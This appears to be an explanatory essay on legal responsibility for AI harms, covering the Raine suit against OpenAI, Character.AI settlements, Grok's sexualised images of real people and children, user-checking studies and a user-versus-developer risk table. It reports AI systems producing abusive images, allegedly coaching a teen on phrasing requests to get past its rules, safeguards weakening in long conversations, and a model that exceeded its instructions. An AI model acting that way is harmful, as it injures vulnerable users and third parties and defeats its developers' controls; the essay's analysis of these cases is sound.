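OpenAI makes a stronger argument when it says the chat history shows that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). That could affect whether the product is found to have caused his death. But it would also mean the system had detected the danger more than 100 times and the conversations still continued. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a problem users cannot fix.

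OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told Raine how to phrase requests so that it would answer them, which, if true, means the product helped him break the company's rules.

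In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise a court may reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. OpenAI would find it hard to argue today that it can't foresee conversations about suicide. In October 2025 it estimated that more than a million people a week, or 0.15% of its weekly users, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But it published that estimate six months after Raine died, so this alone doesn't prove what OpenAI knew at the time.

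No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine as one of the cases. The plaintiffs also include people who say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

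Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the states' suits to earlier claims against Meta. Florida had sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the reply "Not so" to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

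A misuse defence may be less useful when a state accuses a company of misleading the public, because a user's breach of the terms doesn't change whether the company overstated its product's safety.

### The Character.AI suits and California's response

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The app displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, but the company's main defence was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. That defence is broader than OpenAI's because it could protect a company even when the user had followed every rule. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept it at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

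Another mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her case into private arbitration because her son had accepted its terms of use at 15.

Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). ABC17 News counted five settled cases, including Garcia's, and reported that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The families avoided a trial, but the settlements left other courts without a final ruling on whether a warning protects a company that offers such a product to children.

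By then Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Unlike a warning, this restriction doesn't rely on a distressed child's judgement, but the company has to work out which users are children.

California's legislature also put duties on the companies. SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by violations sue. On the same day he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. His main objection was that it might amount to a complete ban for minors, but he also gave adolescents' need to learn how to use AI safely as a reason for the veto. This doesn't show that the companies' literacy campaigns influenced him, since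 he could easily have reached that view without them.

### Grok and the undressing of real people

In late December 2025, people on the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. It often did, and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. A study by AI Forensics, described by Computer Weekly, found that 53% of the images it examined contained people in "minimal attire". That category is much broader than abuse and would include some people who had edited pictures of themselves.

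Elon Musk wrote in January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". This comparison leaves out xAI's part in making the image. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas a Grok user may start with an ordinary school photograph and have the company's model turn it into an illegal image. X's new terms, which took effect on 15 January, also made users responsible for both their prompts and the AI's output, according to CryptoRank's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission*.

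The company also changed the product, limiting image tools on Grok's X account to paying subscribers and blocking such images where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. By 15 January it had told Ofcom, the British regulator, that it had stopped the account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

When Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot after the changes were announced, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests, including when they said the subject had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform.

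xAI meanwhile used its terms of use against people on both sides of the abuse. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued the company over sexualised images of her, including one that she said Grok had made from a photograph taken when she was 14. xAI sued her in return for $75,000, CNN reported, arguing that its terms required her to bring disputes in Texas. Many other victims had never agreed to any terms with xAI. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a suit by three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom had appeared in illegal images that abusers made from yearbook and homecoming photographs.

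In July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It was apparently the first such suit by an AI company, according to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), though Maruf's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* calls it one of the first. In its complaint, quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, xAI describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses the man of writing misleading prompts to get around its safeguards. xAI later sued a photographer in Arkansas, who faces more than 200 charges. Families there are also suing, according to OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026).

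If the allegations are true, these men deserve most of the blame for what they did. But in January xAI changed what Grok would make without any change in its users, which undermines the company's description of Grok as a neutral tool. xAI's staffing also matters. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of users.

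Regulators responded quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and Britain and the EU opened investigations that month. Neither investigation had produced a finding by early December. In October, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, after X had fixed a separate weakness in its age checks (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the EU, large platforms must assess the risks of their own services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok.

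Oregon and Virginia sued xAI's owner, SpaceX, in November. They allege that the company misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. SpaceX replied with a statement about protecting children.

The EU also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban applies to providers, who may not put a system on the market without adequate technical safeguards (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026), so the companies that blamed users still face a binding rule.

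The day after the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper system for enforcing it.

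### Do people check, and do parents switch the controls on?

Most people seem to check AI answers rarely. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits. This figure likely underestimates how often people check, because many of the searches were probably trivial and people could check answers in other ways. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

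Warnings can make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities from pictures, then showed them advice from a language model and let them change their answers. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, and others saw it in a form designed to make them think harder. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't improve people's ability to tell when to follow the model's advice.

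Teaching people about AI had a similar result in a small experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025). They gave some final-year school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had all the students solve maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. The students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the text were no better at rejecting wrong suggestions, and they ignored more of the correct ones. A full course might work better than a short text.

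Suppose a million answers contain 10,000 serious errors and users catch 10% of them, leaving 9,000 undetected. If the developer halves the number of errors and users still catch 10%, 4,500 go undetected. To get the same result from a warning alone, users would have to catch 55% of the original errors. But a warning costs the company almost nothing, so it could still be worth having alongside better models.

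The evidence on parental controls comes mostly from social media. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's, about 2% of its roughly 20 million American teenage users. Surveys find much higher use of device-wide controls. In the Family Online Safety Institute's 2025 survey, 47% of parents said they used them on their child's smartphone. Parents may overstate their use, but a control they can set once for a whole phone is also easier to use than one that needs a teenager's cooperation in each app.

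OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many families use ChatGPT's controls. If the figure is closer to Snapchat's than to the figure for phones, the alerts will miss nearly all the teenagers they are meant to help. The families that link accounts may also be the ones that already talk about such things. OpenAI has since begun estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings to those it thinks are under 18. If the estimates are right, this protects children whose parents have never opened the settings.

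Bookmakers' slogans about stopping when the fun stops had a similar weakness because they relied on gamblers to control themselves when they were least able to.

### Which risks a user can control

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For AI, that is sometimes the user and sometimes the developer.

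| Risk | What a user can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| **An invented legal citation** | Look it up before filing it | Make inventions rarer and link to sources |
| **Fraud** | Refrain from it | Detect patterns of abuse and close accounts |
| **Sexualised images of real people** | Refrain from asking for them | Stop the model from making them |
| **Wrong medical advice** | Ask a doctor, if the advice seems doubtful | Test the model's advice and correct its faults |
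| **A teenager in crisis** | Very little, though a parent who knows can help | Recognise the crisis and change the model's response |
| **An agent that exceeds its instructions** | Limit which accounts and files it can reach | Train and test it to stay within its instructions |
| **Theft of model weights** | Nothing | Secure them |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | Nothing | Test for them before release |

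The argument for making users responsible is clearest for legal citations. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers know how to look up a case, can do it in minutes, and already have a professional duty to do so.

Medical advice is a harder case because people often ask a chatbot when they can't judge the answer themselves. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Telling users to check important information assumes that they can recognise which information is important and doubtful. Disclaimers in the answers themselves have also become less common, falling from 26% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 to about 1% in 2025 (Sharma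 et al., 2025).

The last two rows of the table cover much of what the voluntary safety commitments address. Users never see a model's weights and can't access the model before release, so even careful users can't make up for a company's failure to keep these commitments.

### The best case for user duties, and its limits

Developers can't prevent all misuse, partly because a harmful request can look exactly like a harmless one. A request to write a letter asking an elderly man for his bank details might come from a fraudster or from someone writing a training course on fraud, and the user knows which. If developers were held responsible for every such case, they would probably block many legitimate requests, making their products worse for everyone else.

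Some users also work hard to get around safeguards. Terms of use let a company close their accounts, and its records can help the police find them. Some arrests of Grok users followed reports from X, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download can't cut off users by closing accounts, so criminal penalties for users matter even more.

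The law can give duties to both users and platforms. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and neither duty excuses a failure to meet the other.

Punishing abusive users works best when they are few, adult and within reach of the police, so it works badly when a product makes abuse so easy that huge numbers of people try it. xAI has sued at least two users over abusive images, while Grok may have made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. Changing the model was the only response that could work on that scale, even if xAI's first attempt was inadequate.

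Deliberate misuse also strengthens the argument for duties on developers, because terms of use won't stop people who intend to break them. OpenAI's Astra resisted far more attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks than its predecessor did, an improvement that a user agreement could not have produced.

Giving users duties helps least when a model doesn't do what the user asked. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this reason. A careful user could have given that model access to fewer files, but could not have made it follow instructions. If such a model deletes a customer's records or breaks into another company's network, checking its answers afterwards doesn't prevent the harm.
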